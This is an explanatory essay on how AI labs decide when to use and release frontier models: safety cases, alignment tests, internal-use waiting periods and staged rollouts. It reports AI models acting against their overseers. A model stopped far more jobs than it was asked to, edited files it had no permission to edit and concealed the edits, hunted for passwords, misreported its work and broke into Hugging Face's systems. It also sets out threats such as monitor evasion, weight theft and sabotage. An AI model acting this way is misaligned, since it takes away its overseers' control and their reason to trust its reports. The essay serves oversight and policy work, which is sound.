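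Another gap concerns retraining. If OpenAI fine-tunes a model that was below the High level, the new version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect that it is significantly more capable. Training that makes a model less honest but no more capable wouldn't meet that condition.

### When a rival releases first

OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Before adjusting its own safeguards in that area, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

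There is a reasonable argument for this clause. If anyone can already get dangerous help from an unprotected model, strict safeguards on a second model prevent less harm and still inconvenience legitimate users. But staying more protective than the rival is a weak requirement, because almost any safeguard is more protective than none. If every lab had such a clause, all the others could weaken their safeguards to just above the level of the least careful lab.

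The three restrictions also don't cover every way a rival's release can affect a decision. The Safety Advisory Group already considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so a rival's release can influence an ordinary decision without any public acknowledgement.

The clause concerns the level of safeguards and doesn't mention shorter testing. The two should stay separate because a competitor's launch is not evidence about whether OpenAI's own model hides failures or deletes files. A lab that wants to respond to rivals should do so through a signed exception, without changing its test results.

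### Safety cases and reviews between stages

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Unlike a list of passed tests, it should explain why passing them makes the model safe to release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the debate about applying safety cases to frontier AI as "nascent", although other safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that companies set up processes for producing and reviewing safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future regulation.

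The sample criteria could serve as evidence in such an argument. The argument might be that the coding agent is safe for ordinary customers because it rarely hides failures, safeguards stop most deliberate misuse, and the audit would probably have found a serious hidden habit. Writing this out makes it easier to challenge. A reviewer could point out that the audit looked only at coding tasks, while customers will also connect the agent to their email.

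Under OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on training, a weak safety case could stop a run before there is a model to release. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so for now a run can go ahead with documentation that falls short of one. It thinks the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

In November, OpenAI described reviews between research, staff use and release. Each review needs different evidence because the main defence changes at each stage. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation during research, then on alignment tests and close monitoring during staff use, and adds protection against large-scale misuse when it releases the model to customers. A model with weak alignment results could therefore stay in research if the isolation is strong, but those results should rule out staff use.

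### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic used to have a rule that resembled an exit criterion. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on, and sees flexibility as the new version's "fundamental design principle".

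Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, relies heavily on Risk Reports, in which the company argues that its models' risks are acceptable. The policy's timing rules cover these reports and outside reviewers' access. Like OpenAI, Anthropic considers other labs' conduct in its policy, which has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic says the Trust also approves the choice of reviewers.

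Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives four grounds for thinking that severe misalignment is very unlikely, but they overlap. Earlier models went through similar alignment assessments, so a blind spot in the method would weaken both the latest assessment and the reassuring history of those models. To turn the argument into a criterion for ending the pre-release period, Anthropic would have to state which ground's failure would be enough by itself to stop a release.

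The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels and alert thresholds that come before them. When a model reaches an alert threshold, internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. If a model reaches a critical level, general release has to wait until a governance body judges the safety case adequate. The word "adequate" is as open to interpretation as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", and the framework doesn't set a minimum number of days either.

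### Whether alignment assessments are good enough

The main objection to this approach is that alignment assessments may be too weak to support a release decision. In April 2026, Anthropic relied partly on its assessment to conclude that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase alignment risk. But if Redwood Research is right that a model at that level was unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever the tests showed, then confidence in the model's safety comes mostly from people's prior beliefs, and passing the assessment adds little to it.

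How much a pass adds depends on how often the assessment would catch a bad model. Let *q* be the lab's estimate, before the assessment, that the model is badly misaligned, and *c* the chance that the assessment would catch it if it were. Assume that a well-behaved model always passes. After a pass, the probability of misalignment is

*q*(1 − *c*)/(*q*(1 − *c*) + 1 − *q*).

| Estimate before the assessment | After a pass, if it catches half of bad models | If it catches 90% | If it catches 99% |
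|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.4% | 0.25% |

If a lab estimates a 2% chance that its model is misaligned and will accept 1%, an assessment that misses half of all misaligned models is almost good enough, since a pass lowers the estimate to just over 1%. If more capable models raise the starting estimate to 20%, a pass on the same assessment leaves an 11% chance of misalignment. The lab's models could keep passing every test while the evidence from those tests became steadily less adequate.

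A lab can estimate *c* by planting faults, as in the sample set. The estimate will probably be too high, because people plant faults they can imagine, and faults that develop in ordinary training may be better hidden. But a low score would still be informative. If auditors find only 8 of 20 planted faults, the lab should not treat a clean audit as strong evidence.

A failed assessment can also be much more informative than a passed one. If an audit misses half of all bad models, passing it is weak evidence that a model is safe, but a transcript of the model sabotaging its monitor is still good evidence of a problem. A weak assessment can therefore justify stopping a release even when it can't justify approving one. To approve the release, the lab needs other support, such as limits on what the model can access.

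*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers a system in which the government lets companies advance according to the risk each one poses. Companies would have a reason to agree on AI algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer, and they could move ahead when they had a strong safety case. The paper calls a well-implemented version "ideal", but it also notes that risk assessment is subjective, so the system would be vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

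Executives in a company can also read an ambiguous safety case to suit their interests, generously if they want to launch and harshly if they want to hold back a rival team's model. A fixed waiting period avoids this dispute because everyone can agree on when it ends. Narrow criteria avoid part of it, since people can check whether the agent hid failures in 3 of 3,000 tasks without agreeing on the overall risk. They still have to agree on the thresholds, but they can do so before anyone knows which model will fail.

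MIRI, a research institute that expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, makes a broader criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. It argues that any list of warning signs will be incomplete, because frontier AI can fail in ways nobody could have foreseen. It wants developers to estimate the total risk of an approach and halt it if the risk exceeds the expected benefits.

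A recent incident supports the criticism. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company's monitoring wasn't running on that model because the company had underestimated it. A protection that starts only when a lab judges a model dangerous will fail when the lab underestimates a model.

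A lab can write criteria that make release depend less on having predicted the right fault. It can require basic containment and monitoring for every model, whatever its test scores, and treat any behaviour it can't explain as an open finding. That wouldn't satisfy MIRI, and it doesn't answer the question of total risk.

### Thresholds that move after the results

A lab can undermine good criteria by changing them once it knows the results. Astra shows how this can happen without bad intentions. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI had no Critical models then and expected to update the framework before it had one.

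Astra arrived before OpenAI had updated its framework. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. OpenAI paused work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and defined further requirements over the following weeks. On August 18, it announced that it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation on September 1, and the first stage of the release followed two days later.

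OpenAI made its rules stricter and accepted delays rather than relaxing the rules to release a model sooner. But it was writing the standard when it already had a model, Astra, to judge by it, and it knew what Astra's safeguards could achieve. Outsiders would have had more reason to trust a standard written before Astra.

Anthropic (2026) published its rewritten policy on February 24, the same day it opened Mythos Preview to its staff. Nobody outside the company can rule out that the model influenced the policy, though the dates don't show that it did. A lab can prevent this suspicion by setting the criteria for each model before the first capable checkpoint exists. If it changes them later, stricter criteria can apply at once, and looser ones only to the next model.

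Repeated testing can also loosen a threshold without anyone editing it. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of passing a checkpoint that is over the limit. If the lab tests ten such checkpoints and ships whichever passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The lab should therefore report every attempt and give the one that passes a fresh test.

### Training on the test

Retraining a model on the scenarios that exposed a fault can make those scenarios useless as a test without fixing the fault. For example, suppose an agent hides failures in 8% of a set of difficult tasks. After training on those tasks, it hides failures in 0.1% of them, but in 5% of new ones. A lab that checks only the old tasks will believe it has almost eliminated the fault.

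The risk is highest when developers use the same incident for both training and testing. After staff found new failures in its long-running model, OpenAI used them to write new evaluations and to improve the model's alignment. This is a sensible use of rare information, as long as OpenAI keeps some of the failures out of training.

A lab can fit a model to a test even if it keeps the test scenarios out of the training data. This happens if the lab tries 20 training recipes and keeps the one with the best test score. It also happens if the same automated grader rewards the model in training and judges it afterwards, since the model may have learned what that grader misses. The lab can reduce both problems by running a final test set only once on each release candidate and scoring the results with a different grader.

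### Signing off against a launch date

Once a company has announced a release date, the people who sign off on the criteria are under pressure to conclude that the criteria have been met. This pressure usually affects how they interpret the rules more than the written rules themselves. A tester may downgrade a severe finding because a filter blocks most cases, or accept 2,400 tasks as close enough to the required 3,000. Each concession can look reasonable to someone who knows how much a delay would cost.

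OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group tries to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That makes sense when two remedies work equally well. Close to a launch, though, it favours the remedy that can be finished in time, and that may be a crude filter when the model needs retraining.

The best protection is to announce the release date after the criteria are met. If partners need earlier notice or a government review has its own schedule, the lab can announce a range of dates and keep enough spare time for one repair. The people who sign off on the criteria shouldn't report to whoever is responsible for the launch, and an outside evaluator should sign off on at least one criterion.

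A lab will sometimes have good reason to release a model that fails a criterion, for instance when the new model fixes a worse fault in the one customers already use. The lab should then publish an exception in the system card that states the failed criterion, the result, who accepted it and why. Customers can then decide whether to use the model for tasks the criterion covers.

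## How long to wait before a lab uses its own model

Most exit criteria protect customers, but a lab's own staff have often used a model for weeks before any customer does. This internal use can be riskier than customer use. A faulty model can damage a customer's files, but inside the lab it can also write the security code that protects its own weights or produce the data used to train its successor. Internal deployment therefore needs its own criteria, and in November 2026 several people proposed waiting a fixed number of days before it begins.

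### What a model can do inside the lab

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with Mythos Preview in April, reports that staff were already relying heavily on the model for coding, generating data, training other models, security work and building safeguards, sometimes without checking on it often. The model couldn't manage access permissions, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that worried Anthropic.

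Anthropic examined six ways a misaligned model could cause harm. The model could do deliberately poor work across many safety projects, or sabotage one in particular. It could hide a weakness in the company's code for a later model to exploit, or poison that later model's training data. It could copy its own weights out of the company, or keep an unauthorised copy of itself running inside it. Anthropic judged the overall risk very low, though higher than for its earlier models.

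None of the six depends on the model having customers, and several are hard to reverse. A developer can withdraw a released model that misbehaves, but that doesn't fix the data the model has already generated for its successor or correct a safety result that people have already relied on.

*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* points out that labs use unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse the results of safety tests. After reviewing public documents, its author worried that labs largely left this work unmonitored. Anthropic did monitor Mythos Preview's internal use, and found behaviour that the tests before internal use had missed.

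### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Staff could connect these snapshots to coding agents that act without asking for approval at every step. When training showed that Mythos Preview would be much more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic added a 24-hour review to reduce the risk of a misaligned model acting against the company from inside its systems.

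For those 24 hours, only a small testing group could use the model, and nobody could run it in the company's agentic tools. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security carried out about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They ran a larger version of the automated behavioural audit, then a variant in which they suppressed the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness. They checked whether it could evade safeguards, whether it deliberately underperformed in tests of dangerous capabilities, and how much it could work out without writing down any reasoning. They also replayed a week of real prompts that staff had given to coding agents, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. The team turned the results into a single recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block.

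The review found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The model refused to help steal weights or keys even under pressure, and once told the user about a malicious system prompt instead of acting on it. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It sometimes reported steps it hadn't carried out, and in difficult mathematics it submitted proofs it knew were wrong. The team recommended giving staff access to the model.

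Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. When one researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, it stopped every similar job running at the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another case, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then made sure the edits wouldn't appear in the change history. Early versions also searched the memory of running programs for passwords and access keys, and found them in several cases. Anthropic has said it didn't know how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff.

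The review missed this behaviour partly because it was so short. Staff concentrated on the most blatant failures and had not tried the tests on an earlier snapshot to fix technical problems. A longer review would not have removed the other causes. The automated auditor cannot easily simulate the very long working sessions in which the worst behaviour appeared. Restricting the model to a small group made the review safer, but that group gave the model far fewer kinds of task than it would get in general use.

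The behaviour was also rare. Anthropic monitored the model's outputs and found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000, and clear dishonesty in fewer than 1 in 500,000. By the rule of three, testers would need at least 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing one attempt to get around restrictions, and at least 1.5 million for one case of clear dishonesty. A small group producing 10,000 realistic outputs a day would need at least 3 days for the first and 150 days for the second.

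A two-week review with the same methods would therefore probably have caught some of the attempts to get around restrictions, but could easily have missed the dishonesty. To catch rare behaviour sooner, a lab needs more realistic tests or closely monitored use by more people.

Anthropic still thought the review worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside its real agent tools. The review appeared in the April system card as a procedural note, and by August it had its own section in the company's Risk Report.

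### The waits that people have proposed

Anthropic set aside only 24 hours for its review. A waiting period sets a minimum number of days, whatever the tests show. The proposals from 2026 range from 10 days to nine months and also differ in what they forbid.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. A lab would have to wait, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future ones. A qualified government agency could make the wait much longer. Häggström (2026) reproduces the details in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

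Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the period as experimental. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei has said it may become longer.

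*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a more detailed rule. The developer sends an auditor a hash of each checkpoint (a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights). It must then wait a set number of days before anyone inside the company may use that checkpoint for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models have problems that take longer to find, such as problems that appear only in long tasks or when many copies work together.

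In August, the AI Futures Project suggested the longest wait. Companies would have to wait "perhaps 9 months" after a model finished training before using it for AI research.

| Proposal | What starts the clock | What the lab may not do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's law, 60 to 90 days | End of training | Use the model to improve future frontier models | Use models without significantly greater capabilities, and use the new model for other work |
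| Anthropic's experiment, 14 days | End of training | Use the model in research on future models' capabilities | Use models that don't advance the frontier, and use the new model for other work |
| annawang's rule, 10 rising to 90 days | Filing a hash with an auditor | Use the checkpoint for anything except safety testing | Keep training the checkpoint, or use one named checkpoint in an emergency |
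| AI Futures Project, about 9 months | End of training | Use the model for AI research | Use the model for other work |

The emergency exception in annawang's rule is narrow. If a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained a version that could counter it, the auditor could release that one checkpoint early, only for responding to that incident. A standards or legislative body would then confirm or cancel the decision.

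Anthropic's wait covers much less than annawang's. On day 1, an Anthropic engineer could still use the new model to write security software, unless a separate review held the model back. Anthropic's wait would help keep a bad model away from its successor's training data, but would do little to stop it copying its weights or sabotaging a safety project. annawang's rule blocks all ordinary internal use, so it delays all six harmful actions that Anthropic examined.

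A rule also has to define when the wait starts. Anthropic's staff used early versions of Mythos Preview while the company was still training the model. If the wait starts when training ends, the rule has to limit how staff may use earlier versions. Otherwise, a lab could do much of its research with a checkpoint from the week before training ends. Under annawang's rule, a family of models is covered as soon as any of its checkpoints, finished or not, is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.

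### How long a wait gives enough time to test

A waiting period can give people time to test a model, which is the main purpose of annawang's proposal, and it can slow the development of AI, which is the main purpose of Amodei's. A lab can't tell whether its wait is long enough unless it says which of the two it wants.

The example schedule from earlier gives a rough length for the testing. Before staff can use the model, the lab needs to complete its behavioural audit, capability tests, red-teaming and interpretability checks, and then a review. It can test safeguards against customers' misuse later. The table gives the resulting times in calendar days, counted from a Monday.

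| What the lab does before internal use | Calendar days |
|---|---|
| Its own tests and a 3-day review | 17 |
| The same, with an outside evaluation | 24 |
| The same, with one serious fault to repair | 38 |
| The same, with two serious faults to repair | 52 |

A 14-day wait is slightly too short even for the lab's own tests. It matches the 10 business days that METR had with Anthropic's recent models. An outside evaluator who got access on day 1 could therefore finish in time, but the lab would have no days left to act on the results. A 60-day wait leaves time for an outside evaluation and two repairs.

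It is hard to justify much more than 60 days for testing alone, unless the tests themselves take that long, as some may. For example, testing how an agent with a memory behaves after a month of continuous work takes at least a month, and researchers have to start the test again after a repair. This is why annawang expects the number of days to rise.

### How much a wait slows AI development

Slowing development requires a longer wait, because staff continue their research with the previous model, which may be almost as good. How much the wait slows them depends on how much faster they would have worked with the new one.

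A lab that waits *W* days before using its new model loses about *W*(1 − *s*₁/*s*₂) days, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the speeds of research with the old and new models. Suppose researchers work 1.8 times as fast with the old model as they would without AI, and twice as fast with the new one. The lab then loses only 6 days from a 60-day wait. If a later model raises the speed from 5 times to 10 times, the lab loses 30 days from the same wait. Waits therefore delay the lab little while successive models are similar, and much more if AI starts to speed up research dramatically.

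A longer wait can also keep researchers more than one model behind. The table assumes that a lab finishes a new model every 10 weeks, roughly Anthropic's pace in 2026, and that each model has to wait.

| Wait | How far the research model is behind the newest one, in each 70 days |
|---|---|
| 14 days | Level for 56 days, one model behind for 14 |
| 60 days | Level for 10 days, one model behind for 60 |
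| 90 days | One model behind for 50 days, two behind for 20 |
| 9 months | Three models behind for 10 days, four behind for 60 |

Two groups have estimated the effect of these waits using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model of how AI might automate its own development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the project's own figures for two milestones: AI that can fully automate AI research, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

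| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for 60 days |

The figures differ mainly because they measure delays to different milestones. Each new model arrives a little late because researchers built it with an older one, and then it has to wait too, so the delay grows with each model. A 14-day wait delays the automation of research by 2 weeks and superintelligence by more than 5. Lifland's numbers are also medians of very wide ranges, so a difference of a week or two between the analyses means little.

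Lifland's estimates assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a lab's models, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only significantly more capable models, and Anthropic's only those that advance the frontier. Anthropic's capability score for Mythos 5.1 was so close to its scores for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 that the company could reasonably have exempted the model. If a lab exempts such models, the ones its researchers use are never far behind its newest, and the real delay is shorter than the table shows.

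Häggström calculated that if six more generations of Claude lead to a model that Anthropic can no longer control, a 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days. This is more than twice Gould and Bostock's 37 days because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait. Häggström meant the estimate to be optimistic, and still found the offer hopelessly inadequate.

All of these delays are much shorter than Amodei's own goal. In an earlier essay, which Gould and Bostock quote, he argued that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait produces a delay of about a third of a year. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting beyond the 14th adds about 1.9 days of delay. If that rate continued beyond day 60, a lab would have to wait about six months to produce a full year of delay. The AI Futures Project's nine months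 looks less extreme by this measure.

A short wait may still have some value. Lifland considers the effect of a 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thinks it would be good practice for longer ones. In the same forecasting model, a 14-day wait has a larger effect than Anthropic's decision to put off pretraining its next model for six weeks. That decision delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 or 3 days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. Research also continues during a pretraining delay, and researchers use the newest model for it.

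### A fixed wait or a condition

The main alternative is to let a lab use its model as soon as it has shown that doing so is safe. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took this view on the day Amodei's essay appeared. They wrote that progress past successive capability thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Amodei supports a wait, but he also wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a lab starts developing a model or tries to deploy one internally.

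A fixed wait is easier to check. An auditor with a hash, a filing date and the lab's usage logs can tell whether anyone used the model too early, without deciding whether it is aligned. A fixed wait also holds up better under launch pressure, because executives can't persuade anyone that a 14-day wait is over after nine days. Similarly, Lifland favours limits that don't depend on risk assessment because the science is so immature that people will dispute every decision based on it.

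This advantage is smaller when a wait blocks only some uses. Amodei has pointed out that AI companies have used models for years in mundane work such as writing code to filter data. If an engineer uses a new model to repair a data filter, and the next model trains on the filtered data, it is unclear whether the engineer has broken a ban on improving future models. The wait could end before an auditor settles that question. A ban on all use except safety testing leaves fewer unclear cases, but the lab also gives up more useful work.

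A fixed wait's most obvious weakness is that it can pass without anyone doing anything useful. Anthropic has promised not to do certain things with a new model for 14 days, but the promise doesn't commit it to any particular test in that time. Software companies have the same problem when they ban all changes after a failure. According to QCon San Francisco's *The Freeze Paradox* (2026), the summary of a talk by two Netflix employees, such a freeze gives "an illusion of safety" until it ends and all the delayed changes arrive at once. Repairs and security patches have to wait as well. An untested model is as dangerous on day 15 as on day 1, and by then more researchers may be waiting to use it.

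A lab could also get around the wait by applying it to a checkpoint from early in training, then arguing that the final version is close enough to count as the same model. Tying the wait to a hash of the exact weights prevents this, but then every repair produces a new hash and a new wait. A lab that finds a fault on day 10 would lose weeks by fixing it and could start using its model on time by ignoring it. A shorter wait for repaired models would reduce this incentive, but an auditor would have to judge whether the lab had also made the model more capable.

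Continued training is another possible loophole. annawang's rule lets a lab keep training a checkpoint while it waits, so the lab could present a much better model as further training of the same weights. annawang rejected the alternative of also blocking training of the next checkpoint, because labs would then save fewer checkpoints for testing, and because better training methods would accumulate during the delay and could produce a sudden jump afterwards.

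A fixed wait is also just as long for a modest upgrade with clean results as for a model that tried to hide its actions from a monitor. The second model should wait longer, but a fixed wait alone doesn't require it to.

It is probably best to require both a minimum wait and exit criteria, so that staff get the model only after the wait has ended and the model has passed. The wait gives testers a period that nobody can shorten, and the criteria keep staff from using a model that fails. For a coding agent, the criteria might include no open severe findings, a successful search for planted faults, and monitoring that already works on the lab's real tools. If the model passes on day 9 of a 14-day wait, testers can spend the remaining days on longer tasks. If it has not passed by day 14, staff still don't get it.

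This wouldn't satisfy people who want to slow development, because a lab with good test results could proceed after two weeks. They would need a longer minimum or a different kind of limit. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies can use for AI research.

### Using only released models for research

Brinton argues in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI* that labs should use only publicly released models for their own research, a rule that doesn't require setting a number of days. Outsiders could then see the most capable model any lab was using to build its next one.

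At present, the public can't use models as capable as those available to most Anthropic employees. Brinton measured the gap from late February to late September 2026, using data METR had published on how much AI speeds up the company's research. On average, the best model most employees could use scored about 5 points higher on Anthropic's capability index than the best public model, or 5.4 points higher after allowing for the time when the public couldn't use Fable. That is about twice the gain from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, which was about 2.5 points.

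Under Brinton's rule, a lab that wanted to do research with its new model would have to release it, so it could no longer keep its strongest models for itself. Someone in the lab would also have to defend the release to the public. But the rule rewards early release. A model can be too dangerous for the public for reasons that have little to do with research. Anthropic, for example, withheld Mythos Preview from general release because it could find and exploit security holes. Under the rule, a lab in that position would have to give up a very useful research tool or find reasons to release it.

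The rule also has to define what counts as a release. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, but the public gets only Fable, with its safeguards. If releasing Fable entitles Anthropic's staff to use the version with some safeguards lifted, they will be using a different product from the one the public has tested. If it doesn't, safety researchers may not be able to use the version they need to study.

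Delaying only the public release can widen the gap, so *Beware delaying public deployment* advises against it unless the developer also delays development and internal deployment. One of its examples is Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from the public for months, which protected outsiders from attacks but left the company free to use the model in its own research. A waiting period for internal use deals with this directly without pushing a lab towards releasing anything.

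Brinton concedes that the rule wouldn't slow AI development enough by itself. Its effect would depend on how long labs take to release their models. With Mythos Preview, the rule would have delayed research use by at least 42 days, the time between wide internal use and the limited release, but it would barely delay a lab that released its next model within a week.

### Rivals

A lab that waits alone risks falling behind its competitors. Lotz reported that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. This helps explain why Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone while Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the need to keep pace. Häggström rejects this excuse and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any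 chance to delay doing so, whatever others do.

A law would mostly solve this problem among American labs, but it wouldn't bind foreign ones. Amodei opposes stopping or pausing development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". How long the United States could wait depends on its lead over China, which outsiders can estimate only from public models.

In the forum discussion *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, Abu Baker (2026) argued that American labs could slow down for about a month without risking their lead. According to a reply, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, scored 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. An American model, GPT-5.5 Pro, had first passed that score on April 23, which puts the Chinese model six months behind. One pair of models is weak evidence, and the lead may be longer if American labs have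 stronger unreleased models than Chinese labs do.

With a six-month lead over China, a 14-day wait looks acceptable, since it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days, or about two-thirds of the lead if China's progress stayed the same. The loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese companies train partly on the outputs of American models and can steal American methods. The AI Futures Project expects an American slowdown to slow China too, by leaving less to copy.

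These figures make a nine-month wait harder to defend. An American lab would have to do its research with models at least nine months old, while a Chinese lab six months behind could use its newest model. The Chinese lab would have the better model for research, although probably much less computing power to run it on. Lifland proposes an international agreement, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead the United States has.

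## Releasing in stages after the tests

After a model passes its tests, a lab can release it to a few customers, watch what happens, and add more if nothing goes wrong. Software companies do this because their tests miss faults too. If the lab can catch a fault at an early stage, before it affects many people, it may not need to spend weeks looking for that fault before release. However, this approach works badly for some faults.

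### How a canary works

The first stage is usually a canary. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, treats it as an experiment with two groups that run side by side.

Engineers first choose the canary population, the share of traffic that gets the new version. It has to be small enough to limit the damage but large and varied enough to represent everyone else. The remaining traffic stays on the old version as the control group. Both groups run at the same time because people use a service differently from day to day. If engineers moved everyone to the new version on Monday and compared the results with Sunday's, they couldn't tell whether a difference came from the release or from the start of the working week.

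Next, the engineers choose what to measure. Google suggests ranking the measures by how well they reflect problems that users notice, and keeping perhaps a dozen at most. For a web service, failed requests and slow responses are good measures. Processor use is a poor one because it can rise without affecting users, which causes false alarms, and staff who get too many of those start to ignore the canary. The engineers also decide how far each measure may differ from the control before they treat the release as bad.

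The canary has to last long enough to handle a representative mix of requests, including those at the busiest time of day, when performance faults tend to appear. If the system does long jobs such as encoding video, the canary must last at least as long as one job. The release schedule sets an upper limit. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, and a company that follows this advice can run a fairly long canary if it releases weekly, but can't run each one for a week if it releases daily.

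Finally, the engineers compare the two groups. If the canary's error rate is close to the control's, they widen the release. If it isn't, they pause or roll back, which means returning the canary's users to the old version. They can also use several stages of increasing size. In the first, they look for obvious faults such as crashes, and in later stages they add measures that need more traffic to give a clear result.

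In Google's worked example of a canary release, a new version fails 20% of requests but gets only 5% of the traffic, so the service as a whole fails 1% of requests. If engineers need an hour to notice and roll back, a service with a million requests an hour fails 10,000 of them, compared with 200,000 with a full release. An overall error rate of 1% can look like ordinary noise, so the engineers have to count errors separately for each version. Google notes that the calculation covers only availability and not incidents such as a data leak. The damage from a leak doesn't shrink in proportion to the traffic.

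### Rings and automatic rollback

Microsoft describes how one of its major teams releases software in five rings. Each ring has different users because each should expose different faults.

| Ring | Users | Faults it should expose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Microsoft's own staff, who tolerate bugs | Most of the bugs that affect users |
| 1 | Customers who use many of the product's features | Faults in areas the team doesn't test extensively |
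| 2 | Public accounts, ideally free ones with varied uses | Problems of scale |
| 3 | Large internal accounts and European customers | Problems of scale inside Microsoft, and international problems |
| 4 | Everyone else | Anything left |

The team waits for a "bake time" between rings. Microsoft considers 24 hours enough for most faults to appear, as long as they include a period of peak use. A fix for the most severe type of bug may go straight to the affected systems, and one for the next level only has to pass through ring 0. Fixes for milder bugs go through every ring.

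Slack, the workplace messaging company, focused on stopping bad releases quickly. Slack's *Deploy Safety* reports that the company's own changes had triggered 73% of the incidents that customers noticed. Customers treated interruptions shorter than about 10 minutes as a "blip". For its most important services, Slack therefore aimed to detect a bad release before it reached 10% of the machines running the service, and to detect and repair it within 10 minutes automatically or 20 minutes by hand.

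By January 2025, about a year and a half after the programme began, the hours of customer impact from Slack's changes had fallen 90% from their peak. Measuring from the peak overstates the programme's effect, because that quarter, February to April 2024, would probably have been followed by a better one anyway. But the sharpest improvement came after Slack introduced automatic rollbacks that April, as one would expect from the programme's goals. Slack also found that each project took three to six months to show its full effect in the incident figures.

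Governments now recommend much the same sequence. *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide by the American agencies CISA and FBI and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC), lists planning, testing, internal use, a canary release and then a gradual rollout. The agencies want companies to write down acceptable error rates before they release anything, and to have the equivalent of an emergency stop button. They also warn that recovery needs extra care when a company can't roll back automatically.

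### The CrowdStrike update

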